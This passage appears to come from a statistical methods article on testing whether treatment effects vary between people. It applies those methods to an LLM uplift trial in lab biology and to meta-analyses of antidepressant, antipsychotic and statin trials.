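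Turning a graded measurement into success or failure creates a similar problem. Several outcomes in the trial by Hong and colleagues began as instrument readings, such as the share of living cells or the number of viral genome copies per milliliter. For virus production, they lowered the success threshold to a fifth of its original value after the study, but before they knew who was in which arm. The readings do not depend on a threshold and could in principle be used to compare spread between arms, though anyone who never submitted a sample has no reading.

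### Times, counts and spread that grows with the mean

Completion times have a limit too, because the study ends before everyone has finished. Hong and colleagues counted people who never succeeded as having taken the whole available period. For RNA quantification, which participants could attempt for only the last 23 days, the average time was 22.1 days in the LLM arm and 22.9 in the internet arm. The confidence intervals imply SDs of about 4.3 and 2.4 days. The LLM arm's times appear far more spread out, but only eight people in that arm and five in the other finished, and almost everyone else was counted at the cutoff, so a difference of a few finishers can produce a gap like this.

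Times usually need to be analyzed on a different scale, even without a cutoff. If AI cuts everyone's time by 30%, slow people save more hours than fast ones, and the variance falls to 49% of its original value. Taking logarithms turns a constant percentage saving into a constant shift, so the analyst can compare the spread of log times, or compare the quantiles that both arms reached before the study ended.

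Counts behave similarly. Suppose everyone has a one in eight chance of success on each attempt at a task without AI, and a one in five chance with it. The number of attempts needed falls from 8 to 5 on average, and its SD falls from 7.5 to 4.5. The variance therefore falls by almost two thirds, even though everyone's chances improved equally.

The coefficient of variation, the SD divided by the mean, accounts for this kind of relationship. If AI multiplies every outcome by the same factor, the mean and SD both change by that factor, so their ratio stays the same. Mills and colleagues consider the measure legitimate only for outcomes with a true zero, where one value can meaningfully be twice another, and where a mean of zero would imply an SD of zero. They say a correlation between means and SDs across trials, which some researchers have used to justify the measure, is not a reliable guide.

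Their example is cholesterol, which meets these conditions. Across 22 trials of statins, the variance in the treated arms was 0.66 times that in the control arms, which suggests that the drugs lowered high cholesterol the most. But the coefficient of variation was slightly larger with statins. The smaller variance is therefore what one would expect if the drugs lowered everyone's cholesterol by about the same percentage, and the slightly larger coefficient of variation is weak evidence that the percentage varied somewhat.

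Hours worked and genome copies per milliliter also have a true zero, but most rubric scores do not. Neither do the depression scales that researchers have used to compare coefficients of variation in a dispute about antidepressants. Suppose both arms have an SD of 10 points and the means are 40 without AI and 50 with it. A constant gain of 10 points would produce this result, yet the coefficient of variation falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing of substance, but the coefficients would become 0.071 and 0.067.

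### People who do not use the AI

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, LLM use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (pieces of text) per person. Two people in the LLM arm withdrew within 48 hours without opening the tools. Forty percent of the arm never uploaded an image, although METR notes that images may be useful for troubleshooting experiments.

When some people given access to AI don't use it, the effect of access varies between people. This counts as treatment effect variation if the question is what happens when people get access, but not if it is what the AI does for people who use it. METR describes trials of this kind as measuring a model's maximum capability combined with people's ability to use it, and comparing the spread of outcomes cannot separate those two either.

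The analyst can count non-users from usage logs and use the earlier formula for noncompliance to estimate how much variance non-use could add. If the two people who never opened the tools were the only non-users and everyone else gained 10 points, the effects would have an SD of just 1.6 points. Under-use is harder to assess. People who wrote more to the LLMs were not clearly more successful at growing cells, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio per SD of use ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so a strong relationship remains possible. This comparison is also not randomized, and heavy users may differ from light users in other ways. Simply removing non-users from the AI arm would create a similar problem, because the analyst cannot identify and remove the people in the control arm who would not have used the tools.

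### Uneven dropout

In the same trial, 12 people in the internet arm and 13 in the LLM arm left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues counted them as not completing the study in their main analysis. Leaving them out changed the cell culture results from 68.8% against 55.3% (p = 0.059) to 79.7% against 62.5% (p = 0.025).

With graded scores, counting dropouts as zero or leaving them out can distort the spread. Suppose that the people who stay have a mean of 50 and an SD of 10 in either arm, and that 10% of the internet arm and 16% of the AI arm drop out. If dropouts score zero, the variances are 315 in the internet arm and 420 in the AI arm, a ratio of 1.33. If dropouts are left out instead, and the weakest tenth of the internet arm dropped out while everyone in the AI arm stayed, the internet arm's variance would fall by about 29% for bell-shaped scores. The ratio would then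 be 1.40 even with no effect on anyone's score.

Neither of these differences is evidence that AI raises some people's performance more than others'. If AI keeps discouraged people in the study, it has a real effect on attendance. Researchers should compare how many people dropped out of each arm, when and why. They can also compare the spread of pre-test scores among those who remained, as Mills and colleagues did with starting severity in the depression trial. They can then rerun the analysis with the missing scores set to plausible high and low values.

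Outcomes that depend on completing an earlier step cause the same problem, even if no one drops out. In Hong and colleagues' trial, only people who had kept cells alive could try to produce a virus. Comparing the variation in virus yields among those who tried would mean comparing two selected groups, and LLM access may have affected who reached that step.

### Inconsistent grading

Inconsistent grading adds to an arm's variance without changing anyone's work, so the extra spread is not evidence that the treatment's effect on performance varies. Grading could be less consistent in the AI arm if fluent text makes errors harder to spot.

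Researchers can measure the grading noise by having two graders independently score the same sample of work from each arm. Half the average squared difference between their scores estimates the variance that a single grader's inconsistency adds. Suppose the total variances are 120 in the AI arm and 105 in the internet arm, and the average squared differences are 40 and 10. The noise variances are then 20 and 5, and subtracting them leaves a variance of 100 in both arms.

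Hong and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using instruments, including an automated cell counter and DNA sequencing. They also mixed samples from both arms before assessment and blinded the assessors to who had used LLMs. Blinding is harder for written plans, because graders may recognize a chatbot's style.

### Luck on the day

An AI system can also change how much luck affects scores. A chatbot that gives excellent advice on some days and wrong advice on others would spread out the scores of equally able people, while one that reliably warns about contamination would bring them closer together. Mills and colleagues list an intervention's effect on within-person variability as one possible cause of unequal variances.

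Whether this counts as a varying effect depends on the definition. The treatment's effect on that day's scores does differ between people, so the constant-effect hypothesis is false. But no one consistently benefits more than others, so different people would benefit most if the trial were repeated.

*Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* recommends repeated measurements, which can separate luck from lasting differences between people. If each person does two similar tasks under the same condition, and luck on one is independent of luck on the other, the covariance between the two scores estimates the variance due to lasting differences. The rest of the variance is due to luck. If the variance is 100 in the internet arm and 150 in the AI arm, and the covariance is 50 in both, AI has doubled the variance due to luck and left the variance due to lasting differences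 unchanged. If the covariance in the AI arm is 100 instead, the extra variance comes from lasting differences, which is much better evidence that AI helps some people more than others.

Luck still matters for misuse, because someone who needs to succeed only once can benefit from an AI system that gives erratic advice, provided that a failed attempt has only minor consequences. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues could attempt each task as often as they liked.

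## What have comparisons of spread found in practice?

Medical researchers have compared the spread of outcomes between arms in hundreds of trials, mostly to find out whether a treatment works much better for some patients than for others. Treated patients' outcomes have usually varied about as much as those of untreated patients, or slightly less. Researchers disagree about what this means, especially for antidepressants, where several teams analyzed the same trials and some reached opposite conclusions.

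### Why medicine pools trials

A single trial is usually too small to detect anything but a large difference in spread, so Mills and colleagues recommend combining trials in a meta-analysis where possible. The analyst calculates the log SD ratio in each trial, then averages these values, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Each treated group is compared only with the control group of its own trial, so every comparison is still between randomized groups. The ratio has no units, so trials that used different scales can be combined. Volkmann and colleagues, for example, combined trials that had used eight versions of depression questionnaires.

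Pooling trials greatly improves precision. For normally distributed scores, the smallest detectable SD ratio is 1.38 in a single uplift trial with 76 people per arm, and pooling ten such trials would lower it to 1.11. With the 58,687 patients in the antidepressant analysis by Volkmann and colleagues, the smallest detectable ratio is about 1.02.

But pooling only reduces chance error. If patients who respond less to placebo gain more from the drug, and this cancels the extra variance in every trial, the pooled ratio will be near 1 however many trials are pooled. Trials can also offset each other, since a true ratio of 1.20 in half of them and 0.83 in the other half would average out to 1. This is why most meta-analyses also estimate how much the true ratio varies between trials. For antidepressants, that variation was very small, with an SD of at most 0.02 on the log scale.

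### Results for different treatments

The next table gives the main results as SD ratios. For the first three rows, these are the square roots of published variance ratios.

| Treatment | Trials | SD ratio, treated to control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statins (outcome: cholesterol) | 22 | 0.81 | 0.69 to 0.95 |
| Computer-based therapy for depression | 11 | 0.91 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Treatments of all kinds | 208 | 0.94 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
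| Antipsychotics | 52 | 0.97 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| Antidepressants | 169 | 1.01 | 1.00 to 1.02 |

The first two rows come from Mills and colleagues. The variance ratio for statins is 0.66, which a similar percentage reduction in everyone's cholesterol could largely explain. The ratio for therapy is 0.82, from 11 trials with 44 to 216 participants that used the Beck Depression Inventory. The online therapy trial discussed earlier is one of the 11, so this result doesn't independently confirm it. The evidence is also borderline, because the interval for the ratio reaches 1.00, although the interval from a meta-analysis of the difference in variances excludes zero. Mills and colleagues add that the questionnaire's minimum score of zero may have reduced the variance in the treated arms.

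The third row comes from *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, a survey of trials published in 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2013. The average variance ratio was 0.89. Variance was significantly higher in the treated arm in 14 of the 208 trials and significantly lower in 26. The survey concludes that only one trial in five shows evidence of varying effects, which suggests a limited role for tailored treatment.

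This conclusion is too strong. Most single trials could not have detected moderate variation, so the four in five that found no significant difference are largely uninformative. But about 10 of the 208 trials would have shown a significant difference by chance alone, and more if the outcomes had heavy tails. The survey also left out 334 of 542 eligible trials, mostly because they didn't report enough about the spread of their outcomes.

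The survey includes a check on the quality of its data. Randomization should make the arms' variances equal before treatment, apart from chance, but the baseline variance ratios differed between trials far more than chance would explain. Removing the four most extreme trials reduced the estimated excess variation from 0.31 to 0.07. One of the four had recorded its "baseline" values a month after treatment began. A few reporting errors can therefore look like large differences in variance, and anyone who pools published SDs should run the same check.

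The treated arms had lower variance only when improvement meant a lower value, as with pain or blood pressure. When improvement meant a higher value, the variances were equal on average. A treatment that reduces everyone's symptoms by the same percentage would lower the variance, and so would a floor at zero symptoms. The average of 0.89 is therefore weak evidence that treatments mainly help the most severely ill, although the survey tentatively favors that explanation.

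The antipsychotic result comes from Winkelbeiner, Leucht and colleagues (2019), who analyzed 15,360 patients in *Evaluation of Differences in Individual Treatment Response in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders*. They had expected personal differences in response to increase the variance on drugs, but they found a slight decrease and concluded that the average effect is a reasonable assumption for the individual patient. A true ratio of 0.97 would mean that effects do vary, and that patients who would improve less on placebo tend to gain more from the drug, with a correlation of −0.24 or stronger. However, the SD of the effects could be as small as 3% of the placebo SD, so the ratio doesn't show that the variation is large enough to matter.

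### The antidepressant dispute

Antidepressants lower depression scores by about 2 points more than placebo on the 17-item Hamilton scale, which runs from 0 to 52. Estimates of the smallest benefit that matters to patients range from 3 to 7 points. The 2-point average could mean that everyone gains 2 points, in which case the drugs do little for anybody, or that a minority gains 10 points and the rest gain nothing, in which case the drugs are very valuable to that minority.

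Several teams looked for varying effects in the same collection of 522 trials of 21 antidepressants. Those who compared SDs found no evidence of them. One team compared coefficients of variation (the SD divided by the mean). Its paper, *Individual Differences in Response to Antidepressants* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, February 2020), reported that responses varied 14% more on antidepressants than on placebo, according to an NHS summary. An accompanying editorial welcomed the result as support for personalized treatment.

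Two groups wrote to the journal about possible flaws in the paper. The team then checked its work and reported an error to the editor, and the journal retracted the paper in June 2020. According to the retraction notice, as quoted by Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatry, the coefficient of variation was an incorrect analysis and the findings did not hold up under a proper one.

The coefficient of variation can mislead here because it changes even when a drug has the same effect on everyone. Volkmann and colleagues measured each patient's improvement during the trial. On placebo, the mean improvement was about 8.8 points, with an SD of 7.7. If a drug added exactly 2 points for everyone, the mean would rise to 10.8 and the SD would stay at 7.7. The coefficient of variation would fall from 0.88 to 0.71, a ratio of 0.81. Volkmann and colleagues estimated a ratio of 0.82 from the real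 trials, almost exactly what a constant effect would produce.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the outcome is the depression score at the end of the trial, with a mean of 14 points on placebo and 12 on the drug, and the SDs are equal. The coefficient of variation is 17% larger on the drug. A drug with the same constant effect can therefore appear to make patients' responses more or less varied, depending on how researchers record the outcome.

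Volkmann and colleagues estimated how strongly the SD depends on the mean by regressing the logarithm of the SD on the logarithm of the mean. Comparing SDs directly is right if the slope is 0, and comparing coefficients of variation is right if it is 1. The slope across the trials was 0.10 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.16). At that slope, a drug that raises the mean improvement by 22% would raise the SD by only 2%. Ignoring the differences between questionnaires would have inflated the slope to 0.25, because questionnaires with more points tend to have both larger means and larger SDs.

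They then re-estimated the SD ratio, adjusting for the difference in means between drug and placebo, and got 1.00 (interval 0.98 to 1.02). The adjustment made little difference. It isn't needed to test whether everyone gained the same number of points, since a constant gain leaves the SD unchanged.

Maslej, Furukawa and colleagues (2021) published a corrected analysis under the same title, *Individual Differences in Response to Antidepressants*. It covered 91 trials with 18,965 patients and found no evidence that outcomes varied more on antidepressants than on placebo. The estimated SD ratio was 1.02 (interval 0.99 to 1.05). Physician's Weekly quotes their statement that this result is compatible with treatment effects whose SD is as large as 16 points. Constantin Volkmann, who had criticized the first version, coauthored the second. By one count, this was the fifth meta-analysis of the same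 data set, so the agreement between the teams who compared SDs confirms the calculation but adds little independent evidence about the drugs.

### What an SD ratio of 1.02 allows

The next table adds detail to Volkmann and colleagues' calculation, described earlier, of how much effects could vary if the SD ratio were 1.02. (They call it a ratio of variances, but their formulas use SDs.) The first column is the correlation between a patient's improvement on placebo and the drug's effect on that patient. The average effect is 2 points. The third and fourth columns apply if effects follow a bell curve, and the last applies if some patients gain a fixed amount and the rest gain nothing.

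| Correlation | SD of effects | Gain over 7 points | Do worse on the drug | If only some patients respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% gain 3 points |
| −0.2 | 3.7 | 9% | 29% | 23% gain 9 points |
| −0.4 | 6.5 | 22% | 38% | 9% gain 23 points |
| −1 | 15.5 | 37% | 45% | impossible on this scale |

The last column differs from the published table, in which 52% of patients would gain 3.9 points at a correlation of −0.2. That figure seems to come from using the SD of the effects in place of their variance. The published column therefore overstates how common responders are and understates their gains. A mild negative correlation would allow nearly a quarter of patients to gain 9 points each, with nobody harmed.

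Volkmann and colleagues judged large variation unlikely. The pooled trials do rule out effects that have an SD of 6.5 points and are unrelated to the placebo response, because these would produce an SD ratio of about 1.3, far above anything in the data. But a valuable effect in a minority of patients could stay hidden even without a strong correlation between the effect and the placebo response. A later analysis of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) data inferred that about 15% of patients have a substantial drug-specific response. If those patients accounted for the whole average benefit, they would gain 13 points each, and a correlation of −0.28 would be enough to keep the SD ratio at 1.02.

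### Attempts to estimate the correlation

The strongest reply to the case for constant effects comes from researchers who tried to estimate the correlation between a patient's response to placebo and the additional effect of the drug. In *Reappraising the variability of effects of antipsychotic medication in schizophrenia*, McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier meta-analyses had in effect assumed that this correlation was zero or positive. They expected it to be negative, because a patient who improves greatly on placebo has less room to improve further on a drug.

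They estimated the correlation in three ways.

- In one trial, patients who had taken placebo for up to six weeks then switched to an antipsychotic. The researchers used the improvement in the first period as the placebo response and the improvement in the second as the drug's effect. The correlation was −0.62.
- In the same trial, with 384 patients on drugs and 88 on placebo, they predicted each patient's drug effect from age, gender and starting severity, and compared the predictions with the placebo responses. The correlation was −0.32.
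- Across 66 trials with 17,202 patients, they compared the average placebo response with the average benefit of the drug. The correlation was −0.39.

They used the weakest of these, −0.32, to estimate that the drugs' effects average 8.6 points on a standard scale of schizophrenia symptoms, with an SD of 13.5. If the effects follow a bell curve, a quarter of patients do at least 17.7 points better than they would on placebo, and another quarter do at least slightly worse.

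The 95% interval for the SD is only 12.7 to 14.3 points, but this understates the uncertainty because it treats the correlation as known. When the two arms have equal SDs, the formula reduces to

$$\operatorname{SD}(\tau) = -2\rho \times \operatorname{SD}(\text{placebo}) ,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. The estimated variation is then simply proportional to the assumed correlation, and the thousands of patients in the meta-analysis do little to pin it down. With 88 placebo patients, a correlation of −0.32 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.50 to −0.12. The SD of the effects could therefore be anywhere from a quarter of the placebo SD to equal to it.

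All three of McCutcheon and colleagues' methods are biased toward a negative correlation, though the researchers see no reason why they would be. The first method uses the score at the end of the placebo period to calculate both the response to placebo and the later improvement on the drug. A patient who has a bad day when that score is taken seems to have responded poorly to placebo and to improve more on the drug. If symptoms merely fluctuated at random and the drug helped everyone equally, the expected correlation would be −0.5.

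The other two methods have milder versions of the same problem. The second subtracts a placebo outcome predicted by a model that the researchers fitted to the same 88 patients. Even if age, gender and severity predicted nothing, this would produce a correlation of around −0.15 on average. In the third, a trial whose placebo group happens to do well will automatically show a smaller benefit from the drug. McCutcheon and colleagues also acknowledge that a correlation across trials may not hold across patients.

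The true correlation may still be negative, and their argument about limited room for improvement is reasonable. But even a well-measured negative correlation would not prove that some patients are lasting responders, because luck alone also produces such a correlation.

Howes and Chapman (2024) write in *Understanding variability* that this reanalysis found higher variability of treatment response in patients on the drug. That is misleading, because the measured outcomes were not more variable. The reanalysis used a different assumption about how outcomes relate to individual effects.

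They also propose calling variance ratios of about 1.2, 2.0 and 2.6 small, medium and large, by analogy with differences in the spread of height between age groups. These labels are a poor guide to how much treatment effects vary. If effects were unrelated to untreated outcomes, a "small" variance ratio of 1.2 would mean that the SD of the effects was 0.45 times the control group's SD. For antidepressants, this would be about 3.4 points, well above the average benefit of 2 points.

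### Analyses of individual patients' scores

Researchers who have each patient's score can compare whole distributions. Siegel, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this for 11 trials with 23 drug groups in *Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect in psychiatric clinical trials*. They ranked the patients in each arm by improvement and calculated the difference between drug and placebo at 48 points in the ranking. Their measure is the SD of those differences, divided by the SD on placebo. The method uses the same-order pairing described earlier, so apart from chance the measure gives a lower limit on the variation in treatment effect.

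The next table gives their results for 17 of the drug groups.

| Drug and condition | Drug groups | p-values |
|---|---|---|
| Antipsychotics for schizophrenia | 9 | 0.15 to 0.83 |
| Venlafaxine for depression | 1 | 0.034 |
| Dasotraline for depression | 2 | 0.045 and 0.24 |
| Dasotraline for binge eating | 3 | 0.002, 0.003 and 0.011 |
| Psilocybin for depression | 2 | 0.068 and 0.15 |

For venlafaxine and for dasotraline in binge eating, the SDs were nearly equal on drug and placebo. Siegel and colleagues conclude that comparing SDs is a flawed method. In the first binge-eating trial, some patients on placebo improved a lot and others hardly at all, and the drug seemed to help only at the lower end of that range. This is their best evidence, because a second trial showed the same pattern.

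However, they calculated their p-values by simulating trials in which the scores followed a bell curve and checking how often the measure was as large as in the real data, rather than by reshuffling patients between the arms. Real scores with two humps can therefore produce a small p-value even if the drug helps everyone equally. Few patients have scores in the dip between the humps, so if slightly more patients happen to fall on one side of it, the differences near the middle of the line can change by many points. The interval method of Ding and colleagues would be a better test because its reference distribution comes from the actual scores.

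With 23 drug groups, chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05, and only the smallest in the table would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Many of the researchers worked for the drug company Sumitomo Pharma. The lack of evidence that the effects of antipsychotics vary doesn't refute McCutcheon and colleagues, since a lower limit near zero is compatible with wide variation.

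Larger data sets make it easier to separate shape from noise. Meyerson, Pieper and Hoyle (2023), in *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response*, used results from 232 antidepressant trials submitted to the FDA. They included the 57,313 patients with starting scores of at least 20 on the Hamilton scale and measured each patient's improvement as a percentage of their starting score.

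| Position within the arm | Improvement on drug | Improvement on placebo | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −5.0% | −9.5% | 4.5 |
| 25th percentile | 18.2% | 10.0% | 8.2 |
| Median | 46.7% | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 75th percentile | 70.8% | 61.9% | 8.9 |
| 95th percentile | 91.3% | 88.5% | 2.8 |

The difference is about 13 points in the middle of the distribution and only 3 to 5 points at the ends, with intervals narrow enough to rule out chance. So the drug does not shift the whole distribution by a constant percentage. Yet the SD of the 19 percentiles that Meyerson and colleagues list for each arm is nearly the same, 29.0 on drugs and 29.2 on placebo, so a comparison of SDs would have missed this difference in shape.

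Patients cannot improve by more than 100%, which explains part of the pattern at the top but not the small difference at the bottom. The pooling could also have distorted the shape, because Meyerson and colleagues did not know which trial each patient came from and so could not compare patients within trials.

Even so, the minimum variation consistent with these figures is modest. If patients keep the same rank on drug and placebo, the effects have an SD of about 3.4 percentage points around an average of 9. For patients who start at 25 points on the Hamilton scale, that is an SD of less than 1 point around an average benefit of about 2 points. The effects could vary more only if some patients ranked differently on the drug than on placebo.

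Meyerson and colleagues find it plausible that patients mostly keep the same rank in improvement whether they take the drug or placebo, because factors such as worsening social circumstances hold people back either way. They tested this with starting severity, the only trait they had, and found no violation for percentage improvement but a small one for improvement in points. If ranks are stable, almost everyone benefits a little, and patients who would have a middling response to placebo gain the most. To check this, they suggest giving everyone placebo for about six weeks before randomizing them all, then comparing the drug's effect in patients who had improved a lot, somewhat or not at all on placebo.

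## Does a rejection show who gained, and what would?

A rejection means that AI changed some people's scores more than others', but it does not identify those people. This would be true even in a trial large enough to show both score distributions exactly. In the internet arm of such a trial, a quarter of people might score 40, a quarter 50, a quarter 60 and a quarter 70, while the four quarters of the AI arm score 40, 55, 70 and 85. The SD is 1.5 times as large with AI, so the gains must vary, but two opposite accounts of who gained fit these scores.

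| Score without AI | With AI, if ranks are kept | Gain | With AI, if ranks reverse | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 85 | 45 |
| 50 | 55 | 5 | 70 | 20 |
| 60 | 70 | 10 | 55 | −5 |
| 70 | 85 | 15 | 40 | −30 |

The average gain is 7.5 points in both accounts. If people keep their ranks, AI does nothing for the weakest and most for the strongest. If the ranks reverse, AI turns the weakest people into the best performers and makes the stronger half worse. A complete reversal is hard to believe, but many milder reorderings are possible, and the scores cannot rule out any of them. Even the share of people who gained could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. (It is 25% if the weakest quarter jumps from 40 to 85 while the others go from 50 to 40, from 60 to 55, and from 70 to 70.)

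The spread can also grow when AI helps nobody. Suppose the quarters of the AI arm score 25, 40, 55 and 70 instead. If people keep their ranks, the strongest score the same as they would without AI, and the others lose 5, 10 and 15 points, with the weakest losing most. The variance ratio is still 2.25, and the shifted Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the differences between pairs of people are also unchanged, because none of these measures depends on the average. A test of variation would therefore give the same p-value whether AI had raised scores by 7.5 points on average or lowered them by 7.5, so researchers should report the average effect alongside the p-value.

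### What each result supports

Ding and colleagues adapt the opening of *Anna Karenina*: constant effects are all alike, but "every varying treatment effect varies in its own way". A valid rejection supports only the claim that the effects are not all equal on the scale the researchers used. It follows that someone gained more than the average and someone gained less. A rejection does not show:

- how many people gained, or whether anyone lost
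- which people gained
- whether the ablest people gained most
- what made the gains differ.

Ding and colleagues accordingly treat the test as a first step in describing a trial's results.

If the test does not reject, chance could plausibly explain any difference in spread or shape between the arms. This does not show that everyone gained the same amount, that AI harmed nobody, or that the average describes a typical participant. The trial may have been too small to detect variation in gains, or weaker participants may have gained more, offsetting the extra spread. A non-rejection is therefore no reason to skip a planned comparison of gains between people with low and high pre-test scores, which could detect that offsetting pattern.

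### Assuming that people keep their rank

To say who gained from two separate distributions, an analyst has to assume something about how each person's two scores go together. The usual assumption is rank preservation: whoever would come tenth without AI would also come tenth with it. In symbols, for any scores $a$ and $b$,

$$\Pr\{Y(0) \le a,\; Y(1) \le b\} = \min\{F_0(a),\, F_1(b)\} .$$

Under this assumption, the share of people who would score at most $a$ alone and at most $b$ with AI is as large as the two distributions allow. The same-order pairing described earlier then gives each person's gain, and the left half of the table above is correct.

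A pre-test can reveal some violations of this assumption. If people keep their ranks, those in the top quarter of the AI arm would also have been in the top quarter without AI. Randomization makes them comparable to the top quarter of the internet arm, so the two groups should have similar pre-test scores. The same applies at every other rank. If the best performers in the AI arm have much lower pre-test scores than the best performers in the internet arm, AI must have changed some people's ranks.

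Suppose pre-test scores have an SD of 10 points and a correlation of 0.7 with unaided scores. If scores are normally distributed, the top quarter of the internet arm by final score has a pre-test average about 9 points above that of the whole arm. If the correlation in the AI arm is only 0.35, its top quarter is about 4.5 points above average. With 76 people per arm, each top quarter has only 19 people, and a comparison of their averages would detect this difference about a third of the time. A better test uses everyone, by comparing the rank correlation between pre-test and final scores in the two arms. In the same example, it would detect the difference in correlations roughly 80% of the time.

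Even if the data pass the check, people may not keep their ranks, because the check cannot detect overtaking among people with the same pre-test score. Such overtaking could happen if some of them are better at questioning a chatbot. A short test of chatbot skill before randomization would make the check stricter.

### Counting the people who gained

Without assuming anything about ranks, a trial can still show that at least a certain number of people gained. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues, 2021) extends the randomization test to do this. To first test the claim that nobody gained more than $c$ points, the analyst subtracts $c$ from every score in the AI arm and checks whether that arm still ranks higher than chance would explain. If everyone gained exactly $c$, the subtraction recovers the unaided scores, and the test is exact. If some people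 gained less, subtracting $c$ takes away too much, which lowers the AI arm's ranks and makes rejection less likely. The test is therefore valid for any pattern of gains up to $c$. A rejection shows that at least one person gained more than $c$, and trying different values of $c$ gives a lower confidence limit for the largest gain.

The next claim to test is that at most $m$ people gained more than $c$. The analyst does not know who they are, so the test assumes the case that makes rejection hardest, in which they are the $m$ highest scorers in the AI arm and their gains are unlimited. The analyst moves those $m$ scores to the bottom of the ranking, subtracts $c$ from the other AI scores, and repeats the test. If the AI arm still ranks too high, the analyst concludes that more than $m$ people gained more than $c$. This works only with ranks, because removing an unlimited gain can move a person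 no lower than last place but would lower an average without limit.

In an invented trial, the internet participants score 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50, and the AI participants score 55, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The statistic is the number of AI–internet pairs, out of 25, in which the AI participant scores higher. It is equivalent to the Wilcoxon rank sum, a standard statistic that adds up the ranks in one arm.

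| Claim | Pairs won by the AI arm | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| nobody gained | 25 | 0.004 |
| at most one person gained | 20 | 0.075 |
| at most two people gained | 15 | 0.35 |

With 90% confidence, at least two people gained. Repeating the test with points subtracted gives lower limits of 20 points for the largest gain and 5 points for the second largest. Every AI participant outscored every internet participant, but the method establishes only that at least two of the ten gained, because it allows for such an extreme case.

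All of these limits hold simultaneously with 90% confidence, so the analyst doesn't need to correct for testing many claims. The p-value for any true claim is at least as large as the p-value the analyst would get by subtracting everyone's true gain. All the limits are therefore correct unless the second p-value is below 0.10, which happens at most 10% of the time.

When AI helps a few people a lot, a statistic that gives more weight to high ranks works better. The Stephenson rank sum counts the groups of $s$ people, drawn from both arms, in which the highest scorer is in the AI arm. With $s = 2$ it is almost the same as the Wilcoxon statistic, and larger values of $s$ put more weight on the top scores. In simulated trials of 120 people, Caughey and colleagues found that the Stephenson statistic could detect that some people had gained even when the average effect was negative, while the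 Wilcoxon statistic and the difference in means had almost no power. Very large values of $s$ make the test sensitive to outliers, and Caughey and colleagues suggest $s = 10$.

This approach can also show that a treatment helped many people even though its average effect was negative. Caughey and colleagues simulated a trial of 120 people in which 95% gained 2 points and the other 5% lost 50, so the average effect was negative. The 90% lower limit for the number of people who gained averaged about 36, far below the true 114.

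Gains limited to a few people remain hard to establish. With 50 people in each arm, the top three scores would all be in the AI arm 12% of the time by chance, and the top five would all be there 3% of the time. If a method uses only ranks, three very high scores in the AI arm are therefore weak evidence of such gains, however far they are above the rest.

### Chromosome damage in shoe workers

Caughey and colleagues applied the method to data on long-term exposure to benzene, an industrial solvent. The original study compared 58 exposed shoe workers with 20 unexposed people living nearby. Caughey and colleagues matched the 20 unexposed people to 20 exposed workers on age, drinking and smoking, then analyzed the 40 as if exposure had been randomly assigned. The outcome was the percentage of each person's cells that had gaps in their chromosomes.

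The Stephenson statistic gave a 90% lower limit of 14.2 percentage points for the largest effect, compared with 11.1 for the Wilcoxon statistic and 11.3 for the difference in means. With 90% confidence, exposure would increase this kind of damage by at least 1.1 points in at least 15 of the 40 people, and by at least 5.0 points in at least nine of them. The evidence was weaker for other kinds of damage. At least six people would have more chromosome breaks, and at least two would have more rearrangements.

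These figures are only minimums, and Caughey and colleagues point out that reliably estimating the true number requires further assumptions. The confidence level also depends on treating the matched workers as if they had been randomized. If the shoe workers differed from their neighbors in some other way that affects chromosomes, the true confidence could be much lower. A randomized uplift trial avoids this problem.

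### Less cautious bounds

Chen and Li (2024), in *Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects*, show that the original bounds are more cautious than necessary. The bounds allow for the extreme case in which every large gain falls in the AI arm, which is very unlikely when people are assigned at random. Their first improvement uses the fact that the original method counts gainers within the treated arm. In the benzene data, for example, the result is at least 15 of the 20 exposed workers, rather than at least 15 of all 40 people. The analyst can then run a mirror-image test to count the people in the control arm who would have gained, and add the two counts. Each count needs 95% confidence for the total to have 90%.

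In the small trial above, the original method still guarantees only two gainers at 80% confidence, while the combined method guarantees four, two in each arm.

Their second improvement limits how many of the gainers are likely to be in the AI arm. Suppose the claim is that at most 20 of 100 people gained more than $c$, and each arm has 50 people. The original method moves the top 20 AI scores to the bottom. But randomization would put more than 13 of the 20 gainers in the AI arm only about 4% of the time, so the analyst can move just 13 scores and add 0.04 to the p-value, much as the interval method adds $\gamma$.

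Chen and Li test both improvements on a trial of 233 fourth-grade teachers, 164 of whom took courses on teaching electric circuits. The outcome was the change in each teacher's score on a knowledge test. With 90% confidence, the original method shows at least 37.8% of the teachers gained from the courses. The first improvement raises this to 52.4% and the second to 46.4%. Chen and Li recommend the first by default, but the second can be better if the treated scores are much more spread out. When they tripled the SD of the trained teachers' scores, the lower bound on the number of teachers who gained was 54 with the first improvement and 70 with the second.

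An uplift trial would usually give a weaker guarantee. Suppose AI raises everyone's score by one SD in a trial with 50 people per arm and bell-shaped scores, so that all 100 people gain. With the Wilcoxon statistic and 90% confidence, the original method would typically guarantee only about 10 gainers, and combining both arms would raise that to about 18.

In *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, Kim, Su and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the teacher data and found that the result also depends heavily on the choice of statistic. They used the first improvement to calculate, for four values of $s$, the smallest share of teachers who could have gained.

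| Statistic | Share who gained, at least |
|---|---|
| $s = 2$ (Wilcoxon) | 34% |
| $s = 6$ | 52% |
| $s = 10$ | 50% |
| $s = 30$ | 21% |
| All four combined | 50% |

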